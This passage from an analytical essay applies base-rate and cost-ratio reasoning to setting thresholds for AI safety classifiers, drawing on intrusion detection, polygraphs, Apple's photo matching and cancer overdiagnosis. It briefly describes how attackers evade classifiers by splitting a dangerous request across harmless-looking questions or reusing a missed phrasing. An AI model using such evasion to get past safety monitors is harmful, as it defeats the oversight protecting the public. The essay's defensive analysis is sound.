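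*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' rule to software that detects intrusions on computer networks. Its example is a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms would be real. Reducing detection to 70% lowers the share of real alarms only to 58%. But a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be real even with perfect detection.

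Axelsson concluded that a detection system's performance is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, not its ability to recognize intrusions. He compared his requirement with published tests and found several systems with false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, although a few came close. He was concerned about the one security officer who had to respond to the alarms. Research on operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

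Police in Cardiff had a similar result with face recognition at the 2017 Champions League final. According to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, the software scanned about 170,000 fans and flagged 2,470 as possible matches for people of interest. Of these matches, 2,297 were false, so the precision was 7%.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes the choice of threshold in the same terms. The report reviews the use of lie detectors to screen staff at government laboratories, where spies are presumably very rare. It calculates what would happen if 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, took a test more accurate than the research gave reason to expect.

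| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail the test | 1,598 | 39 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the higher threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. The committee called this an unacceptable choice and advised against relying on the polygraph for such screening.

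### Counting by session and by account

All of these percentages depend on the unit being counted. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with 0.01% of messages, a sevenfold difference.

A higher base rate does not by itself make flags more reliable. Suppose the 10 million daily exchanges form 500,000 conversations, or sessions, of 20 exchanges each, and every harmful exchange falls in a different session. The base rate rises from 1 in 100,000 exchanges to 1 in 5,000 sessions. But each harmless session has 20 chances of a false alarm, so about 1% of harmless sessions contain a flag, and precision is still 1.8%.

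Counting by session changes what a classifier can detect. An attacker may split a dangerous request into 20 questions that each look harmless, so the session is harmful even though no single exchange is. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that signs of risk can be spread across messages. Its work on the problem covered self-harm and harm to others, and it said it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

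Over a year, false alarms add up for each user. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, a harmless user with 1,000 exchanges can expect half a false alarm. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%,

and the chance of three or more is about 1.4%. Requiring several flags before acting against an account therefore spares most harmless users.

To see the effect on precision, suppose that in a year the service has 3.65 million users with 1,000 exchanges each, and that 3,650 of them are attackers who each make ten harmful requests. This matches the running example's 100 harmful exchanges a day. If each harmful request had an independent 90% chance of detection, nearly every attacker would receive five or more flags. The next table shows how many harmless users the company would act against, first if errors are independent and then if 1% of users receive half of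 all false alarms. The average false positive rate is 0.05% in both cases.

| Flags needed before action | Harmless users affected, independent errors | Precision | Harmless users affected, clustered errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 million | 0.25% | 840,000 | 0.43% |
| 3 | 52,000 | 6.5% | 44,000 | 7.6% |
| 5 | 620 | 85% | 36,000 | 9.1% |

If errors cluster on the same people, waiting for five flags would still catch about 36,000 harmless people, almost all from the 1% who average 25 false alarms a year. The rule would seem to nearly solve the problem if errors were independent.

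It is more realistic to assume that false flags cluster among certain users. Most people may never be flagged, but a classifier that mistakes one question about viral proteins for a dangerous one will probably mistake the next one too. A virologist asks such questions every day, so raising the number of flags needed from three to five does almost nothing to help them.

An attacker's successes also cluster, because someone who finds a phrasing that the classifier misses can reuse it. If each of an attacker's ten requests had an independent 10% chance of getting through, all ten would get through about once in ten billion tries. With reuse, a true positive rate of 90% could mean that the classifier catches every request from nine attackers and none from a tenth. No rule that counts flags would find the tenth attacker.

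People in other fields have still found good reasons to let evidence accumulate. In *Some Effects of False Positives*, Bennett (1973) considered inspections for missing material at nuclear facilities, where measurement errors alone can look like theft. He concluded that strategies based on cumulative totals are likely to cost less than frequent separate decisions and to work better against some kinds of diversion. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for computer networks, on the grounds that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

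In 2021, Apple planned an account-level threshold. Software on users' devices would compare a digital fingerprint of each photo going to iCloud with fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. Apple's servers would be able to read the matches only after an account had collected about 30 of them. Staff would then review the matching images, and if they were abusive, Apple would disable the account and report it to a child safety organization.

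Apple (2021) found 3 false matches in a test on 100 million ordinary photos. It assumed a much higher rate of one in a million, and chose a threshold of 30 matches so that an innocent account would have less than a one in a trillion chance of reaching it. At the assumed rate, a library of 100,000 photos would have about a 10% chance of at least one false match. Even a library of five million photos, which would average five false matches, would have far less than a one in a trillion chance of reaching 30.

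That calculation also holds only if errors are independent. Open Privacy, a privacy research group, objected that the matching software may not treat all images alike, and that only 500,000 of Apple's test photos were pornographic. Someone who took 40 nearly identical pictures could get 40 false matches from a single chance resemblance. Apple's human reviewers would have had to catch the mistake. *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection* records that Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and later dropped it.

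A threshold of 30 suited Apple's purpose because Apple was looking for collections, and disabling an account and reporting its owner is a severe step. An AI company that wants to stop instructions for a nerve agent cannot wait for 30 flags. It can block an answer after one flag and still require several flags and human review before banning a user.

### From low precision to a bad threshold

The threshold in the running example is too low only if its false alarms, about 56 for each harmful exchange caught, together do more damage than the catch prevents. A precision of 1.8% therefore can't show that the threshold is too low without an estimate of how much damage a missed harmful exchange does relative to a false alarm. Meehl and Rosen's count of correct decisions gives every error the same weight, which is why a system that never flags anything scores highest on it.

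In other settings, people accept alarms that are mostly false without complaint. Scientific American gives the example of fire alarms, which are usually false but impose a small burden compared with the lives they save. A column from USENIX, a computing association, recommends a sensitive test when the problem is serious and the response takes little effort, as when a technician reinstalls a virtual machine whenever its integrity is in doubt. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* similarly argues that, within one system, more false alarms may be justified when they prompt a callback before a large transfer than when they block routine calls.

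Vrieze uses invented numbers to show that changing the loss assigned to each kind of error can reverse a decision while the probability stays the same. Suppose a clinic must decide whether to hospitalize a patient with a 1% risk of suicide. If a missed suicide is assigned a loss of 225 and an unnecessary hospital stay a loss of 100, the expected loss is 2.25 without hospitalization and 99 with it, so the clinic should not hospitalize. If the assigned losses are instead 1,000 and 1, the expected loss is 10 without hospitalization and 0.99 with it, so the clinic should hospitalize, although 99 in 100 such patients would not have needed it.

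Aiming for high precision can also do harm. At its higher threshold, the polygraph is nearly ten times as precise but misses eight spies instead of two. For the classifier with normally distributed scores 4 standard deviations apart and a false positive rate of 0.05%, raising the threshold until precision reaches 50% would cut false alarms from about 5,000 a day to 30, but it would also cut the number of harmful answers caught from 76 to 30. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the 46 additional harmful answers it would miss could enable people to do.

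Low precision matters more when people have to act on the flags. Axelsson's security officer would stop investigating, so false alarms would also reduce the number of real intrusions caught. Human reviewers at an AI company could start ignoring flags too, though an automatic second check would not. The National Research Council's committee also considered what happens after a positive result. Doctors sometimes screen with an imperfect test because they can follow it with a more accurate one, but the committee found no more accurate test to follow the polygraph. It advised that, if agencies used polygraph screening at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation and never directly to action against an employee.

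Psychologists have argued over how far the objection applies. In *Reemphasizing Martin and Terris's (1991a) "Predicting infrequent behavior"*, Martin and Terris defended valid tests against critics who rejected them because they produce many false positives at low base rates. They accepted that criticism in some situations but thought it generally inappropriate for hiring, and they rejected Ben-Shakhar and Bar-Hillel's 1993 objections. Hiring differs from screening chatbot answers because an employer with more applicants than jobs must turn some people away even without a test, so a valid test can reduce the number of mistakes. An AI company without a classifier would block nobody, so each false alarm is a mistake that would not otherwise have happened.

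Precision also doesn't count the attacks a classifier deters. The National Research Council's committee thought polygraph screening might deter spies even though it would detect few of them. If a classifier deterred enough attackers to cut harmful exchanges from 100 a day to 10, its precision at the same threshold would fall from 1.8% to about 0.2%.

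## Weighing a missed harm against a blocked legitimate request

A company can calculate its threshold if it can say how many times worse it is to miss a harmful exchange than to flag a harmless one. This number is the cost ratio, *R*. A company that would accept up to 1,000 needless interruptions to stop one harmful answer has an *R* of 1,000.

### The rule that minimizes cost

Take the cost of one false alarm as the unit, and suppose an exchange has a probability *p* of being harmful. Letting it through has an expected cost of *pR*, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Flagging costs no more than letting it through when

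*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + *R*).

If the company considers a missed harm exactly as bad as a blocked legitimate request, it flags only exchanges that are at least as likely to be harmful as harmless. If it considers a missed harm 1,000 times as bad, it flags any exchange with at least a 1 in 1,001 chance of being harmful.

The same condition in odds is *p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ 1/*R*. By Bayes' rule, those odds are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the score, so at a base rate of *P* the company should flag when

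likelihood ratio ≥ [(1 − *P*) / *P*] / *R*.

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a company that considers a missed harm 1,000 times as bad as a blocked legitimate request needs a likelihood ratio of about 100 to flag an exchange. If it considers a missed harm 1,000,000 times as bad, it needs a ratio of only 0.1, so it would flag even a score that is ten times as common among harmless exchanges as among harmful ones.

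The next table applies the rule to the running example of 10 million exchanges a day. The figures are for the classifier from the earlier sections, whose scores for harmful and harmless exchanges are assumed to follow normal distributions with means 4 standard deviations apart.

| Cost ratio | Likelihood ratio needed | Harmful exchanges caught, of 100 | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99,999 | 19 | 5 |
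| 100 | 1,000 | 61 | 970 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 8,100 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 98 | 228,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 772,000 |

If a missed harm counts a million times as much as a blocked legitimate request, this classifier stops about 8% of all traffic, because it still separates most harmless exchanges clearly from harmful ones. A weak classifier, whose mean scores for harmful and harmless exchanges are only 1 standard deviation apart, would stop 96%.

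Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives each of the four possible outcomes its own cost. The decision still depends on a single number:

*R* = (cost of a miss − cost of a correct flag) / (cost of a false alarm − cost of a correct pass).

Elkan warns that people often measure these costs from different baselines. For an output classifier, the subtraction in the numerator means that the cost of a miss is only the harm that a block would have prevented.

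The ratio can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is at least about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it is at least about 2%. By the same reasoning, a company should use different cost ratios for insults and nerve agents.

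### Better than nothing, but still too low

The classifier in the running example raises about 56 false alarms for each harmful exchange it catches, so it does less damage than having no classifier if *R* is above about 56. Whether its threshold is right depends on the exchanges that score close to the threshold, not on this average.

At a false positive rate of 0.05%, for example, the normally distributed classifier beats having no classifier once the cost ratio *R* exceeds about 66. But the likelihood ratio at its threshold is about 174, so flagging an exchange that scores right at the threshold is worthwhile only if *R* is at least 570 or so. A company with a cost ratio of 200 would therefore do better with this classifier than with none, but better still if it raised the threshold.

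We can also use the marginal figure to infer how a company weighs the two errors from the threshold it sets. A company that chooses a false positive rate of 0.05% for this classifier is acting as if a miss were about 570 times as bad as a false alarm, even if no one there has considered that ratio.

### Treatment thresholds

Doctors often have to treat patients without being sure of the diagnosis. In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer described the therapeutic threshold, the probability of disease at which a doctor with no further tests available is indifferent between treating and not treating. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the threshold is lower for a severely ill patient, because withholding treatment would do more harm. It also notes that researchers still disagree about how best to determine the threshold.

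*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of another test. It replaces the single threshold with two. Below the lower one, the doctor should do nothing, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat at once. Testing is worthwhile only between them, where the result could change the decision. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how to derive both from the original threshold and the accuracy of the test. If the test itself costs nothing, the odds at each are

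lower threshold = (1/*R*) / *LR*⁺, upper threshold = (1/*R*) / *LR*⁻,

where *LR*⁺ and *LR*⁻ are the likelihood ratios of a positive and a negative result.

Suppose an AI company considers a missed harmful exchange 1,000 times as bad as a blocked harmless one, and has a second check that flags 95% of harmful exchanges and 1% of harmless ones. It should let an exchange through if the chance of harm is below about 1 in 95,000, block it immediately if the chance is above about 2%, and use the second check otherwise. With the normally distributed classifier as the first stage, this would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges and block about 2,700 harmless ones. With the same weighting, the best single threshold catches 80 and blocks 8,100 harmless ones. These figures assume that the two checks make independent errors. Any cost or delay from the second check would narrow the range in which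 it is worth using.

Few people set thresholds this way in practice. *The threshold model revisited* reports that clinicians rarely use the model at the bedside and often act above or below the threshold it prescribes. In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, Swets (1992) complained that many important fields did not even appreciate the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation.

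One of his examples was HIV testing, which *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes in more detail. Manufacturers chose thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false positive wastes a pint of blood. The thresholds stayed the same when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people, and across groups whose infection rates ranged from an estimated 30 per 100,000 among low-risk donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the harm from each kind of error were the same in both of those groups, the likelihood ratio needed for a positive result would fall from about 3,000 in the first to about 1 in the second.

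### Net benefit

*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a way to compare tests on this basis. The method starts from the threshold probability at which a patient would choose treatment, because it shows how the patient weighs the two errors. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so missing a cancer counts as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

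The formula is

net benefit = TPR × *P* − FPR × (1 − *P*) × *w*,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and *w* is the odds at the threshold probability, which equal 1/*R*. Vickers and colleagues compare *w* to an exchange rate that converts false positives into true positives.

In the running example, a cost ratio of 1,000 gives a net benefit of 85 a day (90 catches minus 5,000 false alarms divided by 1,000), or 0.0000085 per exchange. The classifier is worth as much as one that catches 85 harmful exchanges a day with no false alarms. At a cost ratio of 50, the net benefit is 90 − 100 = −10 a day, and the company would do better without a classifier.

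Blocking every exchange has a net benefit of 100 − 9,999,900/*R*, which is about −9,900 at a cost ratio *R* of 1,000. At a ratio of a million, it is 90, the same as the classifier's. At any higher ratio, shutting down the service would be better than running the classifier at its current threshold, but lowering the threshold would usually be better than either. The classifier with normally distributed scores has a net benefit of about 99 at its best threshold for a cost ratio of a million.

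### The argument from catastrophe

Some harms are so large that they seem to justify a cost ratio in the millions. The argument has four premises:

1. One missed answer can raise the probability of an attack that kills a very large number of people.
2. Blocking the answer removes that added probability, because the attacker can't easily get the same help elsewhere.
3. A false alarm costs a harmless user a few minutes.
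4. The requests blocked by mistake don't add up to a loss comparable to the attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would kill a million people and one answer raises its probability by one in a million. Missing that answer then causes one expected death. If each victim would have lived another 40 years, that is about 21 million minutes of life lost. If a false alarm wastes five minutes, a miss is about 4.2 million times as bad, and the company should flag any exchange with a likelihood ratio above 0.024.

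The calculation treats every harmful exchange as if it came from someone who could carry out the attack. Many people who ask a forbidden question are curious, are testing the system, or have no laboratory. If only 1 in 10,000 harmful exchanges comes from a capable attacker, the average miss causes 1/10,000 of an expected death, and the cost ratio falls from 4.2 million to 420. The company could instead define "harmful" to include only capable attackers. The cost ratio would then stay at 4.2 million, but the base rate would fall to 1 in a billion. The likelihood ratio needed is about 240 under either definition. Combining the base rate of all harmful exchanges with the harm done by capable attackers overstates the danger by a factor of 10,000.

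A defender of low thresholds can reply that the average is what matters, and a few serious cases can dominate it. If an answer to a capable attacker raised the probability of the attack by one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the cost ratio would be 420,000 even with only 1 such attacker in 10,000. Nobody can measure that increase in probability directly, and it could be larger with a more capable model.

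Elkan's baseline matters when attackers could get the same help elsewhere. If nine out of ten would find it in a textbook, from another model, or by rewording the request, a block prevents only a tenth of the harm, and the cost ratio falls by the same factor. But public information can still be hard to use, and a model makes it easier by collecting scattered facts, correcting mistakes and answering follow-up questions. Rewording also takes time and gives the company more chances to notice the attacker. Availability therefore reduces the cost ratio most for single facts and least for step-by-step troubleshooting.

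How bad a false alarm is depends on what follows the flag. Swets and colleagues discuss a luggage scanner that detected 95% of explosives and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless bags. They cite an estimate that it would have raised 5 million false alarms for each bomb found. Such a scanner is worthwhile only if missing a bomb is at least 5 million times as bad as a false alarm. That is believable if staff respond to each alarm by just opening the bag, but not if they clear the terminal.

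Each false alarm can also do more harm as false alarms become more frequent. The US Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because the alarms seriously distracted pilots and air traffic controllers. Chatbot users who get too many refusals may move to a service with weaker safeguards, where the first company can't screen them at all.

The objection loses much of its force if a flag only starts an automatic second check.

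A few minutes is a fair estimate of the time a false alarm takes from someone who wanted a recipe explained, but it may be far too low for a scientist working on a vaccine. Suppose that one false alarm in a million delays a treatment enough that one person dies. That adds an average of 21 minutes to the original five minutes lost per false alarm, and reduces the cost ratio from 4.2 million to about 800,000. The argument relies on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, so it has to allow the same multiplication for false alarms.

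Scientists whose requests are blocked can usually turn to colleagues, journals and other tools, and most delays are recoverable. Because mass deaths are irreversible, there is a case for giving missed harms more weight relative to blocked requests when an attack could kill very many people, but not so much that blocked research counts for almost nothing.

Even if all the premises are true, a very low threshold can achieve little. In the table above, raising the cost ratio from 100,000 to 1,000,000 catches fewer than two more harmful exchanges a day and adds about 544,000 false alarms. Even that gain depends on harmful scores following a normal distribution, and no threshold short of blocking everything would catch attackers whose unfamiliar wording scores as low as ordinary traffic.

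The argument is therefore strongest for a narrow category, such as help with producing a pathogen, where capable attackers make up more of the harmful requests and the company can give researchers access another way. Anthropic's near-total block on biology comes close to applying the argument to a whole science. The argument does not justify a low threshold for profanity, where no single miss could be catastrophic.

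### Recall first, or few false alarms first

Researchers who test guardrails disagree about which error matters more. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, rank 14 open classifiers by recall because they consider missed harm a greater risk than false positives. They warn against models that look good because their flags are usually correct. ShieldGemma, for example, had the highest precision, 82.2%, but missed 54.5% of the harmful items.

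*Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that four dedicated classifiers raised fewer false alarms on average than general models did, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. One general model with few false alarms also let through a statement, free of slurs and profanity, that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

Qwen Guard, the top model in Harsh and colleagues' ranking, caught 84% of harmful items and flagged about 46% of harmless ones. In the running example, that would mean 4.6 million false alarms a day, or about 55,000 for each harmful exchange caught. The false-alarm rate on everyday traffic would surely be lower. Harsh and colleagues took all their harmless items from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments, and counted a fragment as harmless if its automatic toxicity score was 0.5 or less. Many of the apparent false alarms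 were borderline, but the model flagged about a quarter of even the items that scored 0.3 or less.

Qwen Guard's lead also depends on one decision about its threshold. The model's three labels are safe, controversial and unsafe. Counting "controversial" as unsafe raised recall from 46.8% to 84.0% and lowered precision from 89.1% to 68.8%. Harsh and colleagues considered the trade-off justified and noted that F1 improved by 14 points.

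Their figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 7% to 46%. The change flagged another 37% of the harmful items and another 39% of the harmless ones. A "controversial" label was thus slightly more common on harmless text than on harmful text, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.95. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, acting on that label would be justified only if a missed harm were at least about 105,000 times as bad as a blocked legitimate request. F1 improved anyway because 54.7% of the test items were harmful.

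Ranking systems by recall alone would put one that blocks everything at the top. Swets and colleagues describe a similar practice in aviation, where buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high true positive rate but no false positive rate, and manufacturers were willing to comply.

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, seem to take the opposite view. They write that a supervision system (a model that checks a chatbot's inputs or outputs) must have a low false positive rate to be reliable. Their benchmark, BELLS, tests how well such systems judge users' requests. Its score gives half the weight to avoiding false positives on harmless requests, a quarter to detecting direct harmful requests and a quarter to detecting jailbreaks.

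Half sounds like a lot, but the BELLS score is

(1 + average detection rate − false positive rate) / 2,

which ranks systems in the same order as the Youden index and so implies the same cost ratio, about 100,000 in the running example. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with an average detection rate of 81.7% and a false positive rate of 11.5%, scored 0.851. DeepSeek V3 detected 68.5% with a false positive rate of 0.7% and scored 0.839. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, DeepSeek V3 would be the better choice at any cost ratio below about 82,000.

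In a post about their study, also titled *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the researchers respond to the suggestion that vendors make their products insensitive because false positives are worse than misses. They argue that in safety-critical settings a miss is "much riskier than flagging an occasional benign input", which is close to Harsh and colleagues' position. Much of the disagreement is over how often benign inputs would be flagged. One commenter replied that refusing harmless requests is a terrible experience for users and that people would be annoyed even at 99% accuracy. Another proposed measuring recall on very harmful questions that the chatbot would answer, at a very low false positive rate on real traffic.

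*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor benchmark, drops the combined score. It reports detection, false positives, delay and price separately for 33 systems, because the right balance depends on where a company uses the system. It also revises the earlier finding that general models beat specialized ones. On ordinary harmful content, the best systems of both kinds detected 93% to 96% with similarly low false positive rates, and the specialized systems were typically about five times as fast. The moderation tests leave out borderline requests, so the false positive rates are weak evidence about the cases where the relative weight of a missed harm and a blocked legitimate request would matter most.

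### When to use a cap instead

Perhaps nobody has the numbers needed to set a cost ratio. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* states that the gains and losses behind net benefit are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. In the argument from catastrophe, plausible changes to the assumptions moved the ratio from 420 to 4.2 million. A company could choose almost any threshold and justify it with a ratio in that range.

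The Neyman-Pearson approach caps the false positive rate and needs neither a cost ratio nor a base rate. Swets and colleagues consider a cap appropriate when people can state the highest false positive rate they would accept. An AI company can sometimes state one because it can observe how many refusals drive users away or how many flags its reviewers can read in a day. Outsiders can check whether the company kept to the cap, but not an estimate of how many deaths an answer might cause.

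A cap still implies that a miss is some number of times as bad as a false alarm, and the company should calculate that ratio. For the normally distributed classifier, a cap of 0.05% implies a ratio of about 570 at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and about 5,700 at 1 in a million. If the company believes that a miss in some category is at least 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cap is too strict for that category.

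A rough range for the cost ratio is sometimes enough to choose between classifiers. Vickers and colleagues recommend a test if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable preferences. In the BELLS results, GPT-4 detected more than Gemini 1.5 Pro and raised fewer false alarms, so it had the higher net benefit at every cost ratio. Choosing between Gemini and DeepSeek V3 requires knowing only whether the ratio is above or below 82,000.

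A cap is least suitable when the base rate changes quickly. If attackers find a new method and harmful requests rise tenfold, the cost-based rule lowers the likelihood ratio needed for a flag to about a tenth of its old value, while a fixed cap leaves the threshold unchanged.

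## What medical screening shows about overdiagnosis

Even when a classifier correctly flags an exchange as breaking the rules, blocking it prevents no harm if the user would never have acted on the answer. Screening healthy people for cancer has the same problem, because some of the cancers doctors find would never have made anyone ill.

*Overdiagnosis in Cancer* (Welch and Black, 2010) defines overdiagnosis as the diagnosis of a condition that would otherwise not go on to cause symptoms or death. Unlike a patient with a false positive, who doesn't have cancer, an overdiagnosed patient has a tumour that meets the pathologist's definition of cancer, so further tests only confirm the diagnosis. Overdiagnosed patients therefore count as true positives when precision is calculated.

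A cancer can be harmless because it stops growing or shrinks, or because the patient dies of something else before it causes symptoms. Doctors can't tell at diagnosis which cancers are harmless, so they tend to treat them all. They could be sure that a particular cancer was harmless only if nobody treated it and the patient later died of another cause.

Such cancers can be very common. Welch and Black describe a study in which pathologists examined the thyroid glands of 101 Finns at autopsy, in slices 2.5 millimetres apart. The pathologists found cancer in 36% and reasoned that thinner slices would have revealed it in nearly everyone. Yet the lifetime risk of dying of thyroid cancer, or of having it spread, is about 0.1%. A test that found all of these cancers would be correct every time but would almost never help the patient.

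### Why better survival can mislead

Suppose a woman is diagnosed with cancer at 67, when it causes symptoms, and dies of it at 70. If screening had found the same cancer at 63 and treatment made no difference, she would still have died at 70, but her survival after diagnosis would have been seven years instead of three. This apparent gain in survival is called lead-time bias. Testing Treatments' *Lessons from neuroblastoma screening* explains that it affected the small studies behind Japan's national screening programme for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, because they measured survival from the date of diagnosis instead of the date of birth.

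Length-time bias arises because screening is more likely to find slow-growing cancers. A perfect test every two years is certain to find a tumour that is detectable for four years before it causes symptoms, but has only a one in four chance of finding one that is detectable for six months. If the two kinds are equally common, 80% of the cancers found are slow-growing. Patients with slow-growing cancers would have lived longer anyway, so screening looks successful even if early treatment does nothing.

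Overdiagnosis inflates survival rates further. If 40 of 100 patients with a dangerous cancer live for five years, the survival rate is 40%. If screening also detects 100 harmless cancers, 140 of 200 patients live that long and the rate rises to 70%, although the same 60 people die. *Exploring the uncertainties of early detection results* recounts that researchers saw better survival in the screened group of a Mayo Clinic lung cancer trial as a sign of overdiagnosis, not of benefit.

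A randomized trial avoids these errors by comparing deaths in two whole groups, including people who are never diagnosed. It can also be used to estimate overdiagnosis. Screening finds cancers early, so the screened group has more diagnoses at first. If all the extra cancers were going to cause symptoms, the unscreened group should catch up over the following years. In the Mayo trial, after six years of chest X-rays and sputum tests, the screened group had 143 diagnosed lung cancers and the unscreened group had 87, a difference of 56. The unscreened group made up 10 of that difference in the next five years and none in the following 16. The remaining 46 are about half of the 90 cancers that screening had found.

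### Neuroblastoma in infants

A urine test can detect neuroblastoma before a child has symptoms. Woods, Gao and colleagues (2002), in *Screening of Infants and Mortality Due to Neuroblastoma*, studied a Quebec programme that offered the test at three weeks and six months to all infants born in a five-year period. The US National Cancer Institute's *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)* reports that, among these roughly 477,000 children, diagnoses of early-stage disease in the first year of life more than doubled, but advanced disease in older children did not fall. The death rate from neuroblastoma was 1.11 times that of unscreened children in Ontario (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.92).

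*Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (Schilling, Spix and colleagues, 2002) compared six German states that offered screening with ten that did not. Among nearly 1.5 million screened children, 1.3 per 100,000 died of neuroblastoma, compared with 1.2 per 100,000 in the other states. The estimated overdiagnosis rate was 7 per 100,000, or roughly 100 of the 149 tumours screening found.

Only 2% of those 149 children died, compared with 25% of the 55 children whose tumours the test had missed. The test had mostly found the tumours that were least likely to kill, so the difference in death rates does not show that early detection saved lives.

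The German programme also raised many false alarms. The National Cancer Institute puts its precision at 8.4%. If about two-thirds of the real tumours were overdiagnosed, fewer than 3 in 100 flagged children had a tumour that would ever have caused harm.

Japan screened infants nationwide for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, from 1985 until the government halted the programme in 2004. Ioka, Inoue and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma at 6 Months*, tracked diagnoses in Osaka. Doctors there diagnosed about 28 infants per million each year in the late 1970s. The rate rose to 221 in the early 1990s and returned to 28 after screening ended, with no rise in deaths. Doctors also found direct evidence that some of these tumours were harmless. When Japanese doctors offered 17 couples the option of watching their infant's small tumour instead of treating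 it, 11 accepted, and all 11 tumours shrank.

The Japanese evidence is mixed. One study found 2.8 to 3.9 deaths per 100,000 births among children born during the screening years, compared with 5.4 among those born before. But treatment was improving over the same period, and deaths in Osaka stayed low after screening stopped, which better treatment would explain but screening would not.

### Thyroid and prostate cancer

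In the United States, thyroid cancer diagnoses rose from 4.9 to 10.6 per 100,000 people between 1975 and 2005, while the death rate stayed almost the same. Nearly all of the increase came from small tumours of the type with the best prognosis. The best-known case is South Korea, where many healthy adults had ultrasound scans of the neck, and diagnoses rose sharply while deaths hardly changed. *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a review, estimates that in well-resourced regions almost half of thyroid cancers in men and more than 80% in women may be overdiagnosed.

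Deaths could also stay steady if dangerous cancer became more common but better treatment offset the increase. Welch and Black think it unlikely that the two would cancel out so exactly. Carter (2017) argues more generally in *Overdiagnosis* that diagnosis rates can't establish overdiagnosis without evidence about the benefits and harms of diagnosis.

Prostate cancer screening saves lives but also causes overdiagnosis. The European trial of the PSA blood test randomly assigned about 162,000 men aged 55 to 69 to be invited for repeated testing or to receive no invitation. After a median of 23 years, Roobol, de Vos and Mansson (2025), in *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening*, found 13% fewer deaths from prostate cancer in the screening group. Screening prevented one such death for every 456 men invited and every 12 extra men diagnosed. Roobol told Scheerders, in *Screening reduces prostate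 cancer mortality, even after more than twenty years*, that at least half of the extra cancers would most likely never have caused symptoms. By that estimate, screening overdiagnosed at least six men for each death it prevented.

The same programme's ratio of extra diagnoses to deaths prevented fell with longer follow-up. At 16 years it was higher, at 18 to 1, because the programme had prevented fewer deaths by then and fewer men in the comparison group had been diagnosed.

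Deaths from all causes did not visibly differ between the groups. Derek Rosario, a urologist who advises the UK's screening committee, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to 23 year follow up data from The European Randomized* that about half the men in each group had died. According to Dartmouth Medicine, Black and Welch consider total deaths the best measure of a screening test, because doctors often can't determine what a patient died of. But screening lowered the risk of death from prostate cancer by only 0.22 percentage points, and even a trial of this size can't reliably detect such a small change in total deaths.

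### Mammography, with and without AI

Estimates of overdiagnosis from mammography differ widely. In a trial in Malmö, Sweden, the screened group still had 115 more breast cancers than the control group 15 years after the trial ended. Welch and Black calculate that these extra cancers were 16% of all the cancers diagnosed in the screened group during the trial, but 24% of those that screening found. The screened group also had 62 fewer deaths from breast cancer, or about one for every two women overdiagnosed. Other researchers have estimated one fewer death for every ten women overdiagnosed.

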